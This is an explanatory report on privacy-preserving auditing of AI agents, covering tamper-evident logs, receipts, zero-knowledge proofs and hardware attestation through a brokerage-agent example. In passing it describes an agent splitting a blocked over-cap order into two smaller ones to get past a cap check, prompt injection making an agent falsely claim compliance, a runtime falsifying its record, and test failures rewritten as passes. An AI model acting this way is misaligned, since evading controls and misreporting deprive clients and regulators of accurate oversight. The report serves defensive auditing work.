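# Auditing AI Agents Without Exposing Their Data: Trusted Hardware, Cryptographic Proofs and Conditional Access

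## The audit problem and the tools for it

Privacy-preserving auditing of AI agents means checking what an agent did without giving the auditor all the data the agent handled. An agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps, such as reading a client's file, looking up a price and sending an order. The operator runs the agent and holds its data. The auditor must rely mostly on the record, the stored account of the agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and approvals.

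A record good enough for an audit is also dangerous to hand over. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) make auditability one of ten principles, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both during the run and after it. They also warn that logs hold users' inputs and sensitive tool parameters, which makes them a target for attackers. South (2025), in *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems*, sees a similar tension between privacy and auditability and looks to verifiability to ease it. Verifiability means being able to confirm by technical means that a claim about a system is true, including the claim that its audit trail is accurate and complete.

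### A brokerage, its agent and its regulator

Suppose a brokerage runs an agent that places orders for retail clients. The firm gives the agent two rules: no order may exceed the client's cap, say $50,000, and no client data may leave the firm. Months later, a regulator wants to know whether the agent followed both.

Products close to this already exist. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) describes a Coinbase service, launched in June 2026, that lets AI assistants trade from a user's account within limits the user sets. The German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to such assistants. The cap also has a real counterpart. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to have controls that stop orders above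 pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The rule's text, which Nasdaq reproduces, applies those thresholds "in the aggregate for each customer". A cap on single orders is simpler. The difference matters for an audit because one missing order can make a client's total wrong without affecting the single-order check on any other order.

FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, warns in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) that AI agents may exceed their authority, that their multi-step reasoning is hard to trace, and that they may disclose sensitive data. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA's next report cited agents' "limited auditability" and suggested that firms keep detailed activity logs and give agents no access to trading systems. So the brokerage in this scenario is doing something its regulator advises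 against, and it should expect to be asked for evidence.

Today the regulator could either read all of the firm's records or take the firm's word. FINRA explains that Rule 8210 lets staff inspect and copy a member firm's books, records and accounts for an investigation, complaint or examination. As an example of the second option, FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page refers to a yearly certification in which the chief executive attests to the firm's controls. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, finds the same two options in auditing generally, full disclosure or "trust-me" assertions.

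Reading the whole log exposes far more data than an auditor needs to answer a specific question. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, points out that a retail client's order amount is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits processing to what the purpose requires. An auditor checking whether an order is under a cap needs only a yes or no, not the amount. Full access also doesn't remove the need for trust, because the firm wrote the log, and a regulator who reads every line still can't tell whether someone edited it beforehand.

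The firm's own assurance is weaker evidence still. A certificate about its controls does not establish anything about a particular order. An assurance from the agent itself is worth very little, for three reasons given by Gopalakrishna. First, malicious text in the agent's input (a prompt injection) can make it falsely claim compliance. Second, language models are unreliable at exact numerical checks, and their answers vary between runs. Third, a prose assurance does not specify a precise statement or policy version that anyone could later hold the agent to.

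### Three kinds of secret

The operator's reluctance to open the record is really several reluctances, with different people behind them.

The clients want their names, holdings, orders and messages to the firm hidden from other clients and from outsiders. They also want this data hidden from the company that supplies the model, if the brokerage rents one, and from the regulator's staff when the question doesn't concern those clients.

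The brokerage wants to keep its code and prompts secret from competitors, and from traders who could exploit the agent if they knew its instructions. It may also hesitate to give them to an auditor who could be working for its rivals next month. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that secure hardware can show that a particular program ran, but if the program is private, that alone can't convince an outsider that it has any desirable property.

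The model's weights, the numbers set during training, usually belong to its developer. The developer also wants these hidden from the auditor, and often from the brokerage, because anyone with a copy could run the model without paying. South proposes cryptographic proofs that let a developer support claims about a model's performance without revealing its weights.

The brokerage therefore can't solve the problem by publishing everything. It could publish its own prompts, but it has no right to publish the developer's weights, and its clients never agreed to have their orders shared.

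### Four questions an audit may ask

No record can settle a question as vague as "Did the agent behave?" Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the obtainable records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the brokerage, an auditable claim might be "every order the agent sent for a retail client between April and June was at or below that client's cap, under version 3 of the cap policy, judged on the agent's log and the exchange's log." A single authentic order above the cap contradicts this claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting it requires evidence that the logs captured every order and that each one complied. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the claim is undecidable.

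Audits of agents mostly come down to four separate questions.

| Question | In the brokerage | What a good answer still leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which software ran? | Was it the documented version of the agent, with the cap check switched on? | Whether that software does its job |
| Which model answered? | Did the recorded outputs come from the stated model, or from a cheaper or altered one? | Whether the outputs led to permitted orders |
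| Was the rule kept? | Was each order at or below the cap, and did client data stay inside? | Whether these were all the orders |
| Is anything missing? | Did the agent place an order or send a message that the record lacks? | Whether the recorded actions were permitted |

It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) gives the clearest example, a record that carries a valid signature from the agent but still violates policy. Zhao similarly distinguishes integrity (nobody altered the entries) from completeness (the record leaves out nothing the agent did). A log can't show an event that nobody recorded, so testing completeness requires a second record that the agent doesn't write, such as the exchange's.

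The brokerage's two rules also differ in how hard they are to check. "The amount is at most the cap" is a predicate, a precise yes-or-no condition on data, and a computer can check it exactly. "No client data left the firm" depends on what counts as client data. A message that mentions "the dentist in Leeds who sold everything on Monday" contains no name or account number but could still identify a client. According to Zhao, the records cannot settle whether an agent followed a rule that depends on meaning.

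### Conditional audit access

Between reading everything and taking the operator's word lies conditional audit access. In such an arrangement the record stays closed to the auditor until a stated condition holds, and then opens only as far as the question requires. It has three parts:

1. A record that the operator fixes beforehand. Otherwise the brokerage could write a flattering record after the regulator's letter arrives.
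2. A condition that opens it, such as a client's complaint, a court order or an alert from the exchange.
3. A limit on what the opening reveals: one client's orders for one week, perhaps, or just the answer to a yes-or-no question.

In Rowstron's system, which combines these parts, an AI auditor inspects a company's private files on behalf of an outsider. Before the inspection, the company takes a fingerprint of every file and signs the list of fingerprints, so it can't swap files during the inspection. The outsider may ask a limited number of questions and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" in reply. Everything the company and the AI auditor exchange goes into a private "evidence locker", which the company opens only if somebody compels it to, for instance in court.

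The cap on the number of questions matters because, without it, a regulator could ask "is the order above $25,000?", then "above $37,500?", and so on, and learn any whole-dollar amount up to $50,000 after 16 questions. The condition is the weaker part of this design, because the company holds the key to the detailed findings and an outsider would have to go to court if the company didn't cooperate. Other designs divide the key among several parties.

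### The building blocks

A *hash* function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. The widely used SHA-256 gives "hello" a hash beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" a completely different one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. Recovering the data from the hash is also infeasible, but only if the data are hard to guess. Order amounts are easy to guess, so anyone with the hash of a whole-dollar amount up to $50,000 can hash every possible amount on a laptop and see which one matches.

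A *commitment* fixes this by mixing in a long random number r. For an order of $37,000, the brokerage publishes C = H(37000 ‖ r), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The regulator learns nothing from C. If the brokerage later reveals 37,000 and r, the regulator can recompute the hash and check that it equals C. The brokerage can't feasibly find a different amount and random number that produce C. Gopalakrishna uses a different form, the Pedersen commitment C = vG + rH, where v is the amount. G and H (no longer the hash function) are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, chosen so that nobody knows how to write one as a multiple of the other. Adding Pedersen commitments to 20,000 and 17,000 gives a commitment to 37,000. Likewise, a regulator who knows the cap of 50,000 can turn a commitment to v into a commitment to 50,000 − v without learning v.

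Committing to a million orders one by one would be clumsy, and a *Merkle tree* reduces them to a single hash. Take four entries, e₁ to e₄:

- Hash each entry, giving h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
- Hash them in pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄).
- Hash the results: root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄).

The brokerage publishes only the root. To show later that e₃ was in the record, it gives the regulator e₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The regulator hashes e₃ to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines h₁₂ with h₃₄, and checks the result against the published root. This is an inclusion proof. It doesn't disclose the other three entries, provided each contains some random data to prevent guessing, and for a million entries it needs only about 20 hashes. It can't prove that the brokerage put every order into the tree.

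A *digital signature* ties data to the holder of a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and gives everyone a matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign the number 4, the signer raises it to the 7th power and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 16 and confirming that the remainder after division by 33 is 4. Anyone who can factor the first number in the public key (here 33 = 3 × 11) can work out the private key, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. Real signers also sign a hash of the message rather than the message itself. A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed exactly these data, but not that the data are true.

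*Public-key encryption* uses such a pair of keys the other way round, so that anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. To send the number 5, the sender cubes it, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 26. The recipient, whose private key is 7, raises 26 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 5. In Rowstron's system, the AI auditor encrypts its detailed findings under the company's public key. The outsider also receives a copy but can't read it unless the company helps.

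A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. The classic small example is the Schnorr protocol, in which a prover shows that it knows a secret number x. The arithmetic below uses remainders after division by 23, so the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps. The secret is x = 7, and the public value is y = 2⁷ = 13.

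- The prover picks a random number, w = 5, and sends a = 2⁵ = 9.
- The verifier replies with a random challenge, e = 3.
- The prover sends z = w + ex = 26, which becomes 4 because the powers repeat every 11 steps.
- The verifier checks that 2ᶻ equals a · yᵉ. Both sides come to 16.

Proofs of this kind have three defining properties. *Completeness* (different from the completeness of a record) means that an honest prover with a true statement succeeds, which the algebra guarantees here. *Soundness* means that a cheating prover almost always fails. A prover who could answer two different challenges for the same a could work out x from the answers, so a prover who doesn't know x can be ready for only one. A cheat's chance of success is therefore 1 in 11 in the toy example and negligible with numbers of realistic size. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of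 the statement. The transcript here can't reveal x, because anyone could forge it without knowing x by choosing e = 3 and z = 4 first and then solving for the a that fits.

A proof that a committed order amount is at most $50,000 uses the same kind of algebra but is longer. It covers only the committed value, so if the brokerage commits to $37,000 when the real order was for $73,000, the proof still verifies. Source integrity, the assurance that a value in a proof matches the one in the system of record, has to come from somewhere else.

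A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only for computation, which is meant to protect data and code even if an attacker controls the operating system. An outsider can learn which program the TEE loaded from its attestation, a statement signed with a key rooted in the chip. A TEE can run almost any program, including a language model that reads free text, whereas a zero-knowledge proof needs a statement precise enough to write as mathematics. But the auditor has to trust the TEE's chip and its manufacturer.

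## Making a record of the agent's actions that cannot be altered later

The brokerage first has to decide what to record, because sealing a record against later changes is of little use if it lacks the facts an auditor needs.

### What the record has to hold

A log entry such as "10:14, order tool called" shows that the agent did something, but doesn't contain enough detail to reconstruct the order. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separately measures how many of the relevant actions appear in the log and how many of the necessary fields survive for each one. It also proves that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the log can't establish whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains. For example, because clients change their caps, a brokerage that logs every order's amount but not the cap in force at the time couldn't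 show a regulator whether its agent stayed within the caps.

The record also needs to include failed attempts. Suppose the agent tries to send an order for $73,000, the cap check blocks it, and the agent then sends two orders for $36,500 each. Nothing would look wrong in a log of only completed orders. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent rewrites a blocked email and a person approves the second version.

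*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes eight fields for every event. The right-hand column shows what the brokerage might put in them.

| Field | In the brokerage |
|---|---|
| Intent | The order the model proposed, with all its arguments |
| Policy evaluation | The cap check's verdict and the version of the cap policy |
| Human approval | Who approved, what they saw on screen, and when |
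| Execution | The order as the software actually sent it |
| Effects | The exchange's reply, or an error |
| Context | Hashes of the files and tool outputs the agent had retrieved |
| Code | Hashes of the agent's program and its tools |
| Delegation | Which other agent asked for the order, and with what authority |

Intent and execution need separate fields because software between the model and the exchange may change an order. The model's written reasoning is deliberately left out of the list because it varies between providers, it may contain private data, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The list also lacks the model's version, which the brokerage would have to add.

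### Evidence for two common claims

Zhao works out the evidence needed for six claims that operators often make, including "the deployed agent is the one we documented". To support that claim, the record of each run must identify the model, the definitions of its tools and every control around it, such as the approval step, and all of these must match the versions in force at the time. Documenting the model alone isn't enough, since a brokerage could run exactly the model it described with the cap check switched off. Zhao notes that draft documentation templates from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology cover only datasets and models, and leave whole systems to future work. The operator also writes the identifiers in each record, so without attestation they show only which versions the firm says it ran.

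For the claim "a person approves every external transmission", Zhao constructs a case about an agent that emails documents. The firm's policy requires a *grant* for each email with an attachment. A grant is a permission issued by a separate authorization server, and here it must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. A mail gateway keeps its own log of deliveries. Three emails come out differently:

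- The server logs a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logs a delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and hash. This email complied.
- A user confirms an email in the agent's chat window, and it goes to a press address. The server holds no grant for it. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim.
- The agent's entry for another email names no grant, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. The verdict is undecidable, because a grant may have existed.

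The confirmation in the chat window is not enough to show that a person approved the action, because only the agent's own interface recorded it. Zhao proves this by comparing a history in which a person approved the action with one in which nobody did, where both leave the same records and neither leaves an independent record of approval. Any rule for reaching a verdict from those records must give the same answer for both histories, so if the answer is "supported", it is wrong for the history without approval.

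The brokerage has the same problem if a client taps "yes" to "Shall I rebalance your portfolio?" and the firm later presents this as approval of a $37,000 order for one share. Asking the client about every order separately might only teach them to tap without reading. A grant can instead cover a stated batch of actions, and an auditor can still check it, though no grant shows what the client understood.

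### Chaining the entries

A *hash chain* makes later edits visible. Each entry gets a hash computed from the entry itself and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ entry_i)

The hash of the fourth entry therefore depends on all four entries. Suppose a toy hash function multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the order's amount in thousands of dollars, and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from 0, and the agent places orders for 20, 73, 45 and 15. The firm later changes the 73, which was above the cap, to 37.

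| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original amount | 20 | 73 | 45 | 15 |
| Original hash | 20 | 79 | 59 | 23 |
| Amount after the edit | 20 | 37 | 45 | 15 |
| Hash after the edit | 20 | 43 | 87 | 12 |

If the firm changes only the amount, anyone who recomputes the chain gets 43 where the file holds 79. Replacing the 79 with 43 moves the mismatch to the third order, and repairing that one moves it to the fourth. (With so small a hash the firm could also look for a different amount that gives the same remainder. With SHA-256 it can't.)

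The same entry must always produce the same bytes, or an unaltered record will fail the check because one program wrote 50000 and another wrote 50000.0. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a strict binary format for this reason. They also store the contents of each event outside the chain, where they can be encrypted, and the chain covers only small records holding a hash of the contents. Old client data can therefore be deleted without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that authorises agents' actions and similarly clears the encrypted contents while keeping the rows.

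A free Python package, halo-record, puts such a chain inside the agent. According to *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026), the package stores hashes of the values an agent handles, plus a summary from which it removes anything that matches common formats for secrets and personal data. The filter would probably catch an account number but miss personal details in ordinary words, such as "the dentist in Leeds". A trading record needs commitments rather than plain hashes, because order amounts are easy to guess and check against a hash.

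### Why an outsider must hold the latest hash

The firm could also recompute every hash after the edit. The bottom row of the table shows a consistent chain for the edited orders, and only someone who kept the original final hash, 23, can tell that the chain was replaced. Signing the entries doesn't help if the firm holds the signing key, because it can sign the new chain too.

Zorz describes the same trick for *halo-record*, where an operator deletes an embarrassing day's records and re-seals the chain. The remedy is for a witness outside the operator's control to regularly store the record count and the latest hash. According to the project page, any party can verify that the log was never altered, without having to trust whoever produced it, but this is true only once such a witness exists. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the more general point that an append-only log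 kept within the operator's domain may reveal tampering, but an auditor still has to trust the operator.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer catches. They edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone exposed every reordering and nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the last event because each event in their format stores only its predecessor's hash, so no later event held the last one's hash. Adding Merkle trees over batches of events exposed those changes too. Neither layer caught a *fork*, a second, internally consistent history that starts from the same beginning. Comparing the forked histories with Merkle roots that the recorder had already published exposed all ten forks.

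An outsider can only protect log entries covered by a hash it has already received. If the brokerage sends its latest hash at midnight each day, it can change the record of a morning order until then.

The outsider may be a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time, or a *transparency log*, which is a public, append-only Merkle tree. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that identify websites. A transparency log offers a consistency proof as well as the inclusion proof. The consistency proof shows that the current log begins with an exact copy of an earlier version. Independent witnesses can also sign the root, so that the log's operator can't quietly show the regulator one history and the brokerage another.

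### Who signs the entries

The *agent's own runtime*, the software that runs the model and its tools, is the easiest place to sign the record. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a system that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained entry. Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds across 1,000 calls, which hardly matters when a model takes one to thirty seconds to respond. They put such records on the highest of their four integrity levels because a third party can verify the signatures. But that level doesn't depend on who holds the key, which here would be the brokerage itself.

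A *proxy*, a program that sits between the agent and the services it calls, can sign instead. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a draft standard, specifies signed receipts for decisions to allow or refuse an agent's request, and its accompanying software is such a proxy. A proxy protects the record from a hijacked agent, provided the agent can't reach the proxy's key, but not from the brokerage if the brokerage runs the proxy.

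The *service that receives the call* is the remaining candidate. When the call places an order, that service is the exchange, which sees the order arrive and can hold its own key.

Many log formats are available. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log with hash chaining and optional signatures. A rival draft, *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), acknowledges that chaining records, signing them and verifying them offline are not new. The more useful difference between the designs is who holds the key, and current practice is weak on this point. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the runtime.

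### Sello: receipts from the services an agent calls

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives the fullest design for having the receiving service sign, a protocol named Sello. It has four parties: the agent's owner, the agent, the services it calls, and one or more public transparency logs. The operator who runs the agent may be someone other than the owner, and Figuera assumes that this operator may be dishonest.

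The service needs the owner's public key to encrypt the receipt. It can't ask the agent for the key, because a hijacked agent could supply an attacker's key instead. So the owner's key is in the authorization token, the signed credential that the agent must present anyway. Changing the key would invalidate the token's signature.

When the agent places an order, the exchange then does the following:

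1. It verifies the token and takes the owner's key from it.
2. It carries out the order or refuses it.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt to the owner's key and signs the encrypted package with its own key.
5. It sends the package to a transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

To reconstruct what happened, the owner hashes the token and retrieves from the log every receipt filed under that hash. For each receipt, the owner checks the inclusion proof, looks up the exchange's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the contents. The receipt holds only a hash of the order, so somebody must also produce the order itself. The owner can then catch the edit in the table above, because the hash of an order rewritten to $37,000 won't match the hash the exchange signed for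 $73,000.

In the brokerage, if the client counts as the owner, the token carries the client's key and the client can check on the firm. If the firm is the owner, the token carries the firm's key, and the regulator can see that receipts exist but needs some further arrangement to read them. Encryption doesn't hide which service signed each receipt or which token it belongs to, so an observer could count how often an agent deals with a particular exchange.

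The cryptography takes little computing time. On an ordinary laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. A receipt takes up 467 bytes whatever the size of the action, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. Figuera measured this with a simulated log on the same machine, so the figures exclude the time a real log needs to accept a receipt. A service can submit receipts in the background, after it has answered the agent.

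Sello assumes that at least one service the agent calls is honest and uncompromised. This assumption is too weak to guarantee that the receipt for a particular order is true. If the exchange colludes with the brokerage to issue a false receipt, an honest supplier of share prices can't expose it, because the supplier never saw the order. Figuera answers that a real action often involves several services, so a false receipt will lack matching receipts from the others. That works for a trade that also passes through a clearing house and a bank, but much less well for an action that touches only one service. An agent can also do things that produce no receipt at all, which leaves the record incomplete.

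Someone who steals a service's key can forge its receipts. Sello therefore rejects any receipt that entered the log after the service revoked the key. It relies on the time recorded by the log, because a thief could write any time into the receipt itself. Sello still accepts forgeries that entered the log before the revocation.

Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and concludes that none has the receiving service sign. The paper's own description of one of them, Signet, seems to contradict this, because the called server signs its responses with its own key. Sello differs more clearly in its encryption to a separate owner and its public log. The larger obstacle is that services have to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. A Python kit for Sello now lets a service issue receipts, but an exchange still has little reason to install it unless a regulator or a large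 customer insists.

### Keeping the log on the owner's machine, or anchoring it on a blockchain

*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) avoids the need for cooperation by keeping the record on the personal computer where the owner runs the agents. Agents submit their actions to a program called PunkGo, which checks each action against the agent's permissions and adds it to a Merkle tree. Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the program handled about 400 actions per second. With 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof was 448 bytes and took 19 milliseconds to produce. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical because the program reloads every stored hash each time it adds an entry.

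When Zhang changed an old entry directly in the database, the inclusion proof failed against the original root. But anyone with administrator rights can stop the program, change the database and rebuild the whole tree. That may be acceptable for someone monitoring their own agent, but in the brokerage the administrator works for the firm the regulator wants to check. PunkGo also records nothing when it refuses an action outside the agent's permissions, so the blocked $73,000 order would be missing from the log.

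Agent Flight Recorder, the system with the eight fields, deals with the administrator by publishing hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. It groups events into batches and builds a Merkle tree with root M_t over each batch. It then links the batches:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_{t−1})

The blockchain stores only R_t, which is 32 bytes long, and a pointer to the previous value, so a missing batch breaks the link to the next one. The median time to record an event was about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and each event used 512 bytes of storage instead of 272. These figures come mostly from synthetic workloads, though five real traces from a coding agent showed the same pattern.

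Publishing costs more than recording. Each publication used about 91,800 units of "gas", which Ethereum uses to price computation. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected the cost of 100,000 events at one per second, both on Ethereum itself and on a "layer 2" network, which bundles transactions before settling them on Ethereum.

| Events per batch | Longest wait before publication | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a layer 2 |
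|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The prices assume that Ethereum's currency, ether, trades at $2,500, and they change with each network's fees. Even so, the brokerage could use a layer 2 to leave itself only seconds to rewrite an order, at very little cost.

The record probably doesn't need a blockchain. A blockchain lets parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary check the record, but a regulator can name a transparency log or timestamping service in advance. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that these may be cheaper and simpler in such a case. A blockchain would make more sense in a dispute between two firms whose agents had dealt with each other. With either method, if the firm destroys the logged events, the published hash can't recover them and proves only that a record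 once existed.

### A faithful record of a false statement

All these methods protect an entry only after it is written. Dai and colleagues tested entries that were false from the start. They had a coding agent's runtime keep a hash chain over its own record and made the runtime falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs the runtime left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs, as it should have, because nobody had changed an entry after it was written.

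The problem remains even when the runtime records everything correctly. In another 14 runs, Dai and colleagues inserted a small program that changed the output of failed software tests to passes before it reached either the model or the record. This misled the model, and an independent log of the model's messages contained the same false results. A separate log of the machine's processes recorded the numerical code that each test program returns when it finishes. Those codes revealed the false passes in all 11 runs where a test had failed.

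By design, PunkGo lets the agent run a command itself and report the result, and it checks that the report has the right format but not that it is true. Receipts from a service reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a service can sign false information by mistake. Suppose a price service quotes a share at $37 when it trades at $73. The agent multiplies by 1,000 shares and records a $37,000 order, which passes the cap check and is sent. The price service's receipt is genuine and the brokerage's chain verifies, but the client has spent $73,000, and that figure appears only in the exchange's record of the trade.

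## Attestation: proving which software ran

The brokerage's log may record version 3 of the cap policy and the exact build of the agent, but the brokerage's software wrote those entries. Remote attestation gives the regulator evidence from the chip that ran the agent.

### What a promise about software is worth

Without such evidence, an outsider has to rely on the operator's promise. Companies that run language models for others often offer *zero data retention*, a promise not to store prompts or replies after answering a request. In November 2026 it emerged that some of them had stored data anyway.

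Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks AI to run some of its models, and Fireworks had agreed by contract to keep no data. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, attackers reached Fireworks' machines on 24 October, and Notion learned only while investigating the theft that Fireworks had kept data from its requests. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset on 2 November, and this turned out to be synthetic test data. Four days later Fireworks warned that customer data might be involved, and the final dataset included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. The theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

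The Chinese developer MiniMax also offers zero data retention. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) recounts that MiniMax acknowledged its security system had saved links from customers' prompts and later opened them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. In the brokerage, such a link could lead to a client's account statement.

To look for leaks, the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services between July and November, according to Constantin's *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026). Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, such as keys to empty cloud accounts, so any use of them meant that someone had read the prompt. Dragos found intruders stealing data from three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The thefts don't prove that the providers stored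 anything, but *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that some of the requests stolen in two of the breaches carried the zero-retention flag. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, responded by removing three of them. It also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them only as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026).

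A brokerage that rents its model is in Notion's position. It could tell the regulator in good faith that its supplier keeps no client data, and be wrong. Attestation would let the brokerage check which program handled its requests, a necessary first step towards finding out whether that program stored them.

### How remote attestation works

Suppose the brokerage runs its agent in a TEE and the regulator wants to know which software is inside. The details vary between manufacturers, but the procedure has six steps:

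1. *The chip's key.* The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The manufacturer also issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
2. *Measured start-up.* As the agent's software loads into protected memory, the chip hashes it piece by piece. It chains these hashes in the same way as a log's entries, and the last value is the measurement.
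3. *The nonce.* The regulator sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. *The report.* The software in the TEE creates a new pair of keys for communication. It gives the chip a hash of the public key and the nonce. The chip signs a report containing this hash, the measurement and the version of the chip's firmware.
5. *The checks.* The regulator verifies the signature using the manufacturer's certificate, makes sure that the firmware is recent and debugging is off, and recomputes the hash with its own nonce. It then compares the measurement with the one it expects.
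6. *The encrypted channel.* The regulator uses the public key from the report to open an encrypted connection. Only the software in the TEE holds the private key, so the brokerage's staff and the cloud company can carry the traffic but not read it.

The nonce stops the brokerage from presenting an old report. Including the public key stops it from passing the nonce to a genuine TEE, returning that TEE's report, and then answering the regulator's questions from another machine.

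An attestation made in October cannot show which software placed an order in April, so the brokerage has to collect evidence for a later audit while the agent is running. It could request a report from the chip for every order, with a hash of the order included. With less overhead, the software in the TEE could create a signing key at start-up, have the chip attest to the public half once, and sign each log entry with the private half. Unlike the key to an ordinary signed log, the private key never reaches the firm's staff, provided the attested software has no way to export it. The regulator still needs an outside timestamp to know when each entry existed.

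### Enclaves, virtual machines and GPUs

Intel SGX, the older design, protects part of a single program, called an *enclave*. The brokerage could put only the cap check and the signing key in an enclave, so the regulator would have little code to review. But the operating system stays outside the enclave, so the firm would have to split its agent into protected and unprotected parts.

AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. An existing agent can run in such a *confidential virtual machine* almost unchanged. The disadvantages are that the regulator must trust everything inside, including the operating system, and that the host computer supplies many more inputs, such as disks and hardware descriptions.

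Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which lie outside the main processor's protected memory. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors therefore have their own keys, certificates and confidential mode. Software in the confidential virtual machine sends the GPU a nonce, checks the signed report it returns, and sets up a shared encryption key with it. Data then travels encrypted between the two chips.

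The regulator needs both reports and evidence that the two chips worked on the same request. Without that evidence, the brokerage could show a report from a genuine GPU that took no part in the work. Kang's group audited six TEE-based systems for running AI models and found nine recurring kinds of failure. In some cases, verification succeeded without any evidence linking the processor and the GPU, and in others it succeeded while the wrong model was running.

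Confidential mode slows a GPU only a little, because the slowdown comes mostly from encrypting data on its way in and out. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models on an H100 lost 4 to 8% of their throughput, and less with longer inputs and larger batches. Models running entirely on Intel processors lost under 10% in a TEE and took up to 20% longer to respond.

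### A matching hash doesn't show that the code is good

If the brokerage's cap check has a bug that makes it ignore orders in foreign currencies, the measurement will still match the documented version, because that version has the same bug.

Somebody therefore has to read the source code and judge whether it enforces the cap. The regulator then has to connect this code to the measurement, which is difficult because compiling the same code twice often produces different files, and so different hashes. Compilers may insert the time or a folder name, for example. A *reproducible build* removes such differences, so anyone can compile the reviewed code and get the same measurement that the chip reported.

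WhatsApp's AI features show how difficult this is in practice. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that runs AI models on users' messages inside AMD and NVIDIA hardware so that Meta can't read them. Trail of Bits' security audit, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), found that outsiders couldn't reproduce the virtual machine images, which hinders independent review. Meta has since made progress, but full reproducibility is still a problem. Cloudflare keeps a public log of the signed images (NCC Group, 2025). The log makes it harder for Meta to run a special version for one user without anyone noticing, but researchers still have to work out what each image does.

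If the brokerage doesn't want to publish its code, it could show it to a reviewer bound to secrecy, who compiles it and signs a statement that the resulting measurement belongs to a program that enforces the cap. The regulator would then have to trust the reviewer as well as the chip.

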